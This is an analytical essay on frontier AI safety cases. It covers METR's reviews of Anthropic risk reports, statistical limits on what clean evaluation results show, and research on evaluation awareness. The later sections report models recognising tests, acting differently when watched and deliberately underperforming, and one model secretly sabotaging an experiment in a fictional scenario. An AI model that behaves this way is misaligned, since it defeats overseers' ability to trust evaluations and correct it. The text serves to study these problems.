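How reassuring that agreement is depends on what the reviewers could see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. For the 2025 pilot, by contrast, METR had interviewed key employees, seen sample data from alignment assessments, and asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions the argument needed. The October reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but they had much less opportunity to discover that the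 description was wrong, as it had been for the biological classifiers.

### The automated-research argument

Anthropic's second long-running argument is about models that do research. If models could greatly speed up technical progress, they might upset the balance of power between nations or, if they had dangerous goals, cause a catastrophe themselves. In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research in important fields.

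METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the tests of independent work had saturated, meaning the model did so well that the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members' opinions.

In May 2026, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample had only 16 respondents, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which matters more in a small sample. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

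METR also objected to the argument the survey was meant to support. Models could make AI research much faster long before they could do all of it, and that could be dangerous too. Evidence that full automation was far away therefore did not cover the whole risk.

Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field.

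By August, the question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had become central. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled its pace, which was the company's early-warning threshold. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was less confident than before that the threshold was unmet.

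METR then got much better access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

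These positions are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger does. The disagreement is still serious, because a company that misses its own warning has less time to prepare, even if nothing catastrophic can happen yet. The disagreement also makes METR's complaint in May seem justified, because the problem came from acceleration short of full automation.

### Accepting a conclusion while rejecting its support

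METR's May verdict is not contradictory, because METR assessed two separate questions: how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and how well Anthropic has shown that this is unlikely. A conclusion can be correct even if the argument for it contains a mistake.

Likelihood ratios show how a reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion and still regard the developer's main evidence as almost worthless. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer starts at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that a model cannot automate research. The developer's main evidence is a survey, and a reassuring result has probability 0.9 if the model cannot automate research and 0.5 if it can. The survey's likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.8, which raises the reviewer's confidence to 88%. The reviewer's own tests have a ratio of 10. They raise confidence to 97.6% without the survey and 98.6% with it. METR did not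 calculate its verdict in this way.

The 97.6% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to keep using that model. The safety case still fails, because the survey determines whether the developer has met its burden of proof. The natural remedy is to add the outside evidence to the case, where other people can examine it. If a regulator only records that the reviewer agreed, the developer gets credit for an argument it did not make.

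Another difficulty is that some of the outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and METR's March review also relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Such evidence can justify keeping a model in service, but it could not have justified the release because it did not yet exist. A developer whose safety cases regularly depended on evidence from after release would be finding out whether its models were safe by deploying them.

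An uneventful record is also limited evidence. A company that used a model to automate much of its own research might not tell anyone, so the lack of public reports is weaker evidence against that possibility than against a visible disaster. Opus 4.6's record also offers only indirect reassurance about Mythos 5. Whether the argument is sound matters even when its conclusion is right, because Anthropic will have to assess its next model too, and a method that reached the right answer for poor reasons may be wrong next time.

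### What "very low" means

Anthropic does not attach a probability to "very low" or "low". Its February table rates three of the four risks "very low", with or without the words "but not negligible", yet the summary beneath it describes all four as "low". METR's 2025 review likewise describes sabotage risk from Opus 4 as "low" in one place and "very low" in another. If both organisations sometimes use "low" to include "very low", a change from one to the other is hard to interpret.

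The scope of the rating also changed. In February, the sabotage category included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. In August, Anthropic excluded honest mistakes from the misalignment category, as thezvi notes. Other things being equal, a narrower category should have made the risk smaller, so the increase in the rating may understate, by an unknown amount, how much Anthropic's view had changed.

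Anthropic's reply that the pathways are too poorly understood for a precise estimate justifies not writing "0.3%", but it doesn't justify leaving the words undefined. A company could say that "very low" means less than 1 in 1,000 over the next year and admit that its staff disagree about how far below that the risk is. Anthropic already uses figures for severity in the February report, which gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. Similar rough figures for likelihood would let readers compare one report with the next and notice when a report and its reviewers use the same word to mean different things.

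### Weights that nobody states

METR complained in 2025 that it was unclear how much each source of evidence contributed to the pilot's main claims. It wanted Anthropic to identify the evidence whose failure would change the conclusion. Without that information, a reader cannot tell why the rating stayed at "very low" between the pilot and April 2026 while the models became far more capable. Better monitoring might have offset the increase in capability, or Anthropic might have gradually accepted weaker evidence for the same rating.

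Thezvi makes a related criticism, that the August report several times concedes a version of an objection without changing its conclusion. Under Assurance 2.0, a conceded objection has a definite effect on the claims above it, whereas a writer relying on judgement can sincerely acknowledge a doubt and still give it no weight.

Defenders of judgement can answer that numerical weights would be as arbitrary as the probabilities they rejected, and that experts can show which evidence matters without such weights. METR wrote in its reviews that it would probably have disagreed with the February research rating without the outside evidence, and that it would have been less confident about sabotage without the record of public use. Statements like these tell a reader which evidence to watch. Anthropic has moved in the same direction by naming the pilot's four supports and then acknowledging how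 much depends on Claim 1. It could go further by stating, for each main piece of evidence, what rating it would have given without that piece.

### Reviewers who depend on the company

Anthropic writes the risk reports, builds the models and profits from releasing them. Outside review is supposed to correct for this conflict of interest, but METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to carry it out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, and to redact non-public information from the November review. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study of research acceleration because it could have helped competitors. One of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI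 companies.

METR told Mother Jones that it takes no money from AI labs and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations. No METR employee had equity in Anthropic at the time of the study, and METR's updated policy would require someone with such a job offer to withdraw. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review and that the publication process did not change their conclusions. METR also works with other developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and says where redacted information was important to its findings.

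METR's willingness to criticise is better evidence of independence than any of these rules. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disputed the company's reading of the warning threshold in November, but it endorsed the overall risk rating each time. An honest reviewer would do this if the ratings were right, but so might a reviewer that feared losing access and confined its criticism to the supporting arguments.

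Anthropic also gets reviews from inside the company. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the 2025 pilot, and one of its models, Mythos 5, reviewed the August report. Anthropic gave the model internal documents and published its assessment. According to iXBT, the assessment described the report as mostly candid but criticised it for omitting the most informative incident and for making one section more reassuring than the full record allowed. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. Such criticism is useful when people can verify it, but a model's favourable verdict on its own safety should count for very little.

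Thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not used it. A review that the developer could neither veto nor redact and a second group of experts who saw the confidential evidence and reached a verdict without knowing METR's would both be clear improvements. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, which should make METR's judgement better informed. Everyone else will still have to take that judgement largely on trust, because they cannot see some of the evidence or how the reviewers reason from it to a rating.

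## How much a clean evaluation result can show

Reviewers have to decide how much each test result is worth, whether they weigh the whole case by judgement, count doubts or calculate a probability. The simplest result to assess is a clean one, in which the testers saw no failures. Suppose for now that the test is sound, meaning that the tasks resemble real use, the scoring is correct, and the model does not behave differently because it has recognised the test. Even then, a clean result supports only a limited claim, and reviewers can work out the limit with basic statistics.

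### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers worked this out for safety-critical software about thirty years before anyone wrote a safety case for a frontier model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate, and that the observer starts with no idea what that rate is. The probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is then

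t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is 50%, as mentioned earlier. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 10 clean hours is 99%, but the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

Someone who already knows something about the program can do better, but nearly all of the final confidence then comes from that earlier knowledge. In the simplest version of the model, the median time to failure after a clean test is the observer's starting median plus the hours of testing. An engineer who wants a median of 1,000,000 hours and has time for 1,000 hours of testing must therefore start with a median of 999,000 hours.

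Littlewood and Strigini asked whether a good track record could justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%. Even this figure holds only if the new product is like the old ones, which is doubtful when each AI model is more capable than the last.

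Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement that the chance of failure on a 10-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because the remaining bugs appear more and more rarely. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear.

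AI developers have an advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing helps, and calculate that a system that receives one input a month could meet the same standard after 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second. But they point out that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious problem when the answer is a long piece of code or a plan. AI models are also used on a much larger scale than aircraft software. A harm that happens once in a million conversations will happen about a thousand times in a billion.

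### The rule of three

AI evaluations usually count prompts rather than hours. If each prompt independently has probability p of producing a harmful output, the probability of a clean result on n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest probability of harm per prompt still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For large n, it is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

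*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses them all could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%, or 1 in 174. For a model that refuses all of 2,100 prompts, the limit is about 1 in 700. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research lab of a security company, and describes the mathematics as elementary, so readers can check the figures.

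In the hacking example, suppose the model failed all 20 simulated break-ins. The exact 95% limit is then 14%, so the model might still succeed in one out of every seven similar attempts. The 95% means that a model with a success rate above 14% would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every exercise. It does not mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be below 14%, which would also depend on what the reader believed beforehand.

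The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, and benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, in which the effective number of prompts is

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153, and the limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

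Published results often leave out the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur's example is the report on Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal. Users receive individual responses, so the missing figure matters more for deployment.

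### What a clean result adds

An upper limit shows which rates remain possible, but not how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. The likelihood ratio does. Suppose the claim is that the harm rate is an acceptable s, and the rival hypothesis is that it is a higher rate, d. For a clean result on n prompts,

likelihood ratio = (1 − s)ⁿ ÷ (1 − d)ⁿ.

Kaur looks at claims that a developer has halved the harm rate. If d is 0.1% and s is 0.05%, a model with the higher rate would get a clean result on 520 prompts 59% of the time, compared with 77% for a model with the lower rate. The ratio is only 1.30, so a clean result would raise confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 56%. (Kaur inverts the ratio and reports it as 0.77.) Even if the alternative were a model that never produced harmful output, the ratio would be only 1.68, so the evidence is not weak mainly because the claimed improvement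 is modest.

The same 520 prompts are much more useful when harm is common. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, seeing no failures gives a likelihood ratio of 13.7 in favor of the lower rate and raises confidence in it from 50% to 93%. A 1% rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing none is surprising, while a 0.1% rate should produce only about half a failure on average.

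Suppose a model's failure rate is either d or a lower rate, s. When both rates are small, it takes about ln k ÷ (d − s) prompts without a failure to multiply the odds in favor of s by k. If s is half of d, making those odds ten times as high takes 458 clean prompts when d is 1%, 4,602 when d is 0.1% and 46,049 when d is 0.01%.

Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can change the odds, given a fixed testing budget. When comparing a rate of harm with half that rate, a clean result on 100,000 prompts less than doubles the odds of the lower rate if the higher one is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers who suspect a harm is this rare should stop enlarging the benchmark and find another kind of evidence, but does not claim that any particular harm is this rare. This is good advice, although the 100,000 figure is a judgement about cost, and a developer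 with ten times the budget could test for rates ten times lower. Writing a million prompts that really differed from one another would probably be harder than paying for the tests.

Showing that a new model is safer than the last one is even harder, because both rates are uncertain. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5%, and with AdvBench the chance is 23%.

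### When one failure matters more than a clean result

The probability of exactly one failure in n prompts is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the likelihood ratio for that result is just as easy to calculate. The table gives likelihood ratios for 520 prompts. Each entry shows how many times more probable the result is under the rate it supports than under the other rate.

| Rates compared | Clean result | One failure |
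|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7, for the lower rate | 6.8, for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7, for the lower rate | 1.8, for the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7, for the lower rate | 1.2, for the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3, for the lower rate | 1.5, for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03, for the lower rate | 1.9, for the higher rate |

For rare harms, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. The two are equally strong when the higher of the two rates is about 0.13%, where each has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, in opposite directions. Above that threshold, the clean result is stronger. When the lower rate is half the higher one, the threshold is about ln 2 ÷ n, where n is the number of prompts, so it falls as the benchmark grows. With 100,000 prompts, it is about 0.0007%.

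Kaur presents it as good news for benchmarks that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The figure is correct (it compares the logarithms of the two likelihood ratios, 13.7 and 6.8), but it is easy to misunderstand because both results support the lower rate. One failure in 520 supports it because the higher rate predicts about five failures and the lower rate about three. A single failure supports the lower rate, mildly or strongly, whenever the higher rate is above about 0.27%. A clean result outweighs a failure that supports the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%, and neither result is strong evidence in that range.

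### Why a test's value depends on the difference between models

These calculations also apply to tests without a fixed list of prompts, such as a red-team campaign in which the tester changes tactics in response to the model's answers. They depend on how often the procedure produces a harmful result from a dangerous model and how often it does so from an acceptable one. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. This is the same ratio as for the failed break-ins in the earlier example. A developer comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to match it.

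A campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones is much less useful. A clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. Even five independent clean campaigns give a combined ratio of 7.6, which is less than one clean campaign of the better kind gives. A high success rate therefore does not make a test good, because the ratio is 1 if the test succeeds equally often against both kinds of model.

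Kaur's numbers are illustrative. To measure the first probability, developers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous skill or tendency. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. That seems a serious omission, because without the figure nobody can tell whether a clean result is worth 9 or 1.1. The second probability is harder to measure because someone must first decide which models are acceptable.

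If an expert tries a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the previous answer, testers must also count the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again, preferably with another person.

### "This is rare" and "the model cannot do this"

A single failure can refute the argument that a model is unable to do something, even when the failure rate is low. Suppose a model gives working instructions for breaking into a defended network in response to 1 of 520 prompts. The 95% upper limit on the rate is then about 0.9%, so a safety case can still claim that the model does this for fewer than 1% of such prompts. It can no longer claim that the model is unable to do it, provided the instructions really work.

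Kaur quantifies that proviso with the false-positive probability ε, the chance that the test reports a success for a model that lacks the skill. This could happen if the grader made a mistake, the instructions only looked right, or the tester supplied the difficult step. A reported success has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε in favour of the skill, or 100 if ε is 1%. With a ratio of 100, a success should lower a reviewer's confidence that the model lacks the skill from 90% to 8%.

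This formula assumes that the test was certain to find the skill if the model had it. If the chance was only 20%, the ratio would be 0.20 ÷ 0.01 = 20, and the reviewer would still be 31% confident that the model lacks the skill. Reproducing the success makes the evidence nearly conclusive. Once testers have a prompt that works, they can run it again, try the instructions on another network and ask someone else to check the result. If that reduces ε to 0.01%, the ratio rises to 2,000 and the reviewer's confidence that the model lacks the skill falls below 1%, even though the original search was poor.

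If a model shows a skill on one prompt, it has the skill, and another thousand refusals show only that most prompts do not bring it out. Kaur goes further and says that a clean result has a ratio of about 1 for questions of capability, however many prompts are tested. That is right for prompts that would rarely bring out the skill, but too pessimistic in general. In the break-in example, a skilled model had a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, so a clean result had a ratio of 9.

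Kaur also warns against comparing the ratio for a reproduced success with the ratio for a clean benchmark. The two ratios measure different things, so comparing them can misleadingly make the success look about eighteen times as strong as the benchmark result. A developer that can no longer use the inability argument can still argue that the harm is rare or that safeguards will stop it. But the rarity argument is weak when attackers can keep trying. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the prompt that worked.

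### Whether the test measures the right thing

All of this holds only if the test measures the property in the claim. Psychologists call this construct validity, a term they developed for tests of traits that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion, such as how often a model refuses a certain type of request, from claims about a construct, such as how harmless the model is. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction between measured claims and useful ones.

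Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. In one example, a biology paper reports that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. Even if the measurement is perfect, the claim could be wrong, because the cells might be breaking the protein down faster.

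Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) applies the same idea to models. The company admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. It says a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be.

The number of refusals is a poor measure of safety. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refused every question on the subject would get a perfect score on a refusal test but fail to support people in crisis or direct them to human help. If it refused all 520 prompts in such a test, the rule of three would put its rate of non-refusal below about 0.6%. More refusals on a longer test would lower that bound but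 would not show whether the model helps people in crisis.

Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. In its separate guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, it also asks them to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail and what evidence supports that choice. If another AI model grades the results, Anthropic wants developers to compare its grades with human experts' grades. These are sensible minimum standards, but a developer could follow all of them and still measure something that has little to do with its top-level claim.

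Some evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks measured, how they measured it and what their creators concluded. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. A good overall score could partly reflect a model's readiness to refuse, which Anthropic warns against relying on. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score. Using so few questions saves money when comparing models, but it cannot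 show that a harm is rare.

A mismatch can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests of whether models could help amateurs make biological weapons arguably miss physical obstacles, such as difficult laboratory work. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an amateur would succeed. A low score may be more informative, because someone who cannot get the necessary knowledge from the model gains little from its help in the laboratory. The same test can be valid enough to support an inability argument but not a claim that the model is dangerous. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter precautions, because the results made the danger plausible.

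The best way to check an evaluation is to compare its results with what it is supposed to predict. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that did better in the evaluation also tended to do better in real use, so the evaluation was useful for ranking them. But some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so their scores did not give the correct rate for real use. A developer could use that evaluation to argue that one model is safer than another, but would need data from real use, or a reliable correction, to claim that violations are below a particular rate.

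## Whether partial results add up when one doubt affects them all

Ten clean results from ten different tests are far stronger evidence than one if the tests would go wrong for unrelated reasons. But if a single flaw could have produced all ten, nine of them may add very little. Littlewood and Wright's two-legged arguments had a mild form of this problem. It is worse with many tests, because the shared flaw limits what the results can show, however many the developer collects.

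### The ceiling on tests that share a flaw

Suppose a working test gives a clean result with probability 0.95 for a safe model and 0.05 for a dangerous one. The test has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case it gives a clean result with probability 0.95 for either kind of model. A dangerous model then gets a clean result with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 6.8.

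Now suppose the model passes five such tests. If each test has its own separate chance of being flawed, perhaps because five teams wrote five scoring scripts, the ratios multiply to about 14,000. But the 10% might instead be the chance of one flaw that affects every test, such as the model recognising tests and hiding a dangerous skill. A dangerous model then passes all five with probability

0.9 × 0.05⁵ + 0.1 × 0.95⁵ = 0.077.

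A safe model passes them all with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so the ratio is only 10.

| Clean results | Likelihood ratio if the flaws are separate | Likelihood ratio if the flaw is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 46 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 14,000 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 200 million | 10.0 |

If the tests shared a flaw, someone who started at even odds would be 87% confident after one test and 91% after ten. If they wrongly treated the flaws as separate, they would be 99.99% confident after five.

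The general formula shows where the limit comes from. Let a be the probability of a clean result for a safe model, b the probability for a dangerous model when the tests are sound, and v the probability that the tests are sound. For n clean results,

likelihood ratio = aⁿ ÷ [v bⁿ + (1 − v) aⁿ] = 1 ÷ [v (b/a)ⁿ + (1 − v)].

Because b is smaller than a, (b/a)ⁿ shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and the ratio approaches 1 ÷ (1 − v). After enough clean results, the flaw is the only realistic way a dangerous model could have produced them, so the ratio depends almost entirely on the chance of the flaw.

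If new evidence lowers v from 0.9 to 0.6, the ceiling falls from 10 to 2.5. The reviewer who was 91% confident should now be 71% confident, even though no test result has changed, and running the tests again will not help. Anthropic made a similar adjustment in words when it moved its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Under the same formula, making the tests more trustworthy can help a developer more than repeating them. A single clean result with v = 0.99 has a ratio of 16, which is more than any number of clean results can reach with v = 0.9.

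Strictly, v is the probability that the tests would be sound if the model were dangerous. A safe model passes whether or not the tests are sound, so its ability to fool them does not matter. A reviewer who thinks the tests are sound for 90% of models may need a lower value for v, because a dangerous model could have more reason to fool them.

The ceiling is also absolute only if a dangerous model passes a flawed test as often as the example assumes, with probability 0.95. If that probability is 0.8, the ratio is 24 after five clean results, 56 after ten and 311 after twenty. Evidence still accumulates, but much more slowly than it would from independent tests. Kaur uses information theory to make a related point, that if a model suspects a test and adopts one policy for all its answers, the results together can reveal no more about the model than that policy does.

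### Whether models can tell tests from real use

The most studied shared flaw is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 says the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments is that a model may recognise tests and behave differently in them.

Models can usually identify a test when asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or ordinary use. It labelled as evaluations 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each category of traditional test, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

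This shows that the clues are there, but not whether the model noticed them while working. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during the tasks. In two groups of alignment tests, the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about the oversight process more generally, which they call metagaming, appeared in 62–76% of the samples and 0.12% of real conversations.

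A model's written reasoning probably doesn't reveal all of its awareness of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that reads one signal from a model's internal activity. At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random user's prompt over 70% of the time. But a separate AI model, acting as a judge, found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted the judge's. The judge found so little awareness partly because its instructions were to choose the lower score when uncertain. The probe may also be detecting differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, which a model can represent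 without concluding that it is in a test.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being evaluated in 10–15% of behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier Anthropic models.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly higher again. It also found that Mythos 5 did not always voice its awareness. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable.

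### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Some models behave better when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion and in 39% of the rest. This comparison cannot show that suspicion caused the difference, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests.

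A model can suspect that it is being tested and still misbehave. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that the correct response to a simulated test might be to refuse, guessed that it was probably expected to do the task, and went ahead. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 times in a fictional AI company where it objected to an experiment. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These samples are too small to compare the two rates.

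Researchers have to change a model's awareness of being tested to find out what that awareness causes, and the simplest way is to tell the model. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment that added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note made almost all the models say more often that they were being tested, and it greatly reduced the bias in their answers. This suggests that the models had not already been acting as though they were in a test, because if they had, the note would have changed little. But the note may also have worked as a hint to behave well.

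Editing a model's written reasoning seems to have less effect. According to Jonnalagadda (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed sentences about being tested and found only a limited effect on the behaviour of open-weight models. One possible explanation is that a model can still recognise a test after those sentences are removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in deployment. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from the reasoning, a gap of 7.0% remained in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

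Other experiments alter the model's internal activity directly, which researchers call steering. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness changed how readily models complied with harmful requests, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an Anthropic experiment on Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing an internal feature linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing much less and misbehave more. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but its tendencies towards deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

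Steering can exaggerate the effect of awareness, because it may also change behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found the neurons in QwQ-32B most strongly associated with remarks about testing and fixed each at its average level for other text. On questions where the model never mentioned testing, with or without this change, its refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Changing random neurons instead lowered it only to 54.5%.

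Feng and colleagues then divided the overall fall in refusals by cause. About half came from the same neurons acting directly on refusal, and the loss of remarks about testing explained only 4–10%. Unspoken awareness could explain at most the remaining 39–47%. Attributing the whole fall to awareness would therefore make its effect look about twice as large as it could have been.

The effect also depends on what the model infers the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it inferred that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it inferred that the user was testing its boundaries. A model that mistakes a safety test for an ability test could therefore look more dangerous than it is.

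Awareness is also not a sign of hidden goals. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering a model with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised its awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming.

Evaluation results may share a flaw even if the model doesn't recognise a particular test. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) describes training three families of models on documents about seven typical features of evaluations. The models then scored safer on safety benchmarks. Ordinary training data that discusses evaluations could have a similar effect on many benchmarks at once.

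Most of these findings concern a flaw that hides bad behaviour only partly. A model that acts unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspects a test has less than a 1% chance of acting safely in 20 independent episodes in a row. The low ceiling applies to a model that reliably recognises tests and deliberately conceals something in all of them. None of these experiments found a frontier model doing that, but they were not well suited to detecting it, so they give little basis for choosing a value of v.

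### Sandbagging

Sandbagging matters most for inability arguments, which depend on models trying their best. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models took MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, first normally and then after being told to aim for particular levels of accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this underperformance. The ability to sandbag therefore seems to grow with other abilities, but the experiment is not evidence that models would choose to underperform without being told to.

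The type of task matters too. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger evaluation awareness led models to deliberately underperform more, except on coding tasks, where they wrote that they intended to do badly but then produced correct code. Tests that require working output may therefore be less vulnerable to deliberate underperformance than multiple-choice tests, at least for the models in that study.

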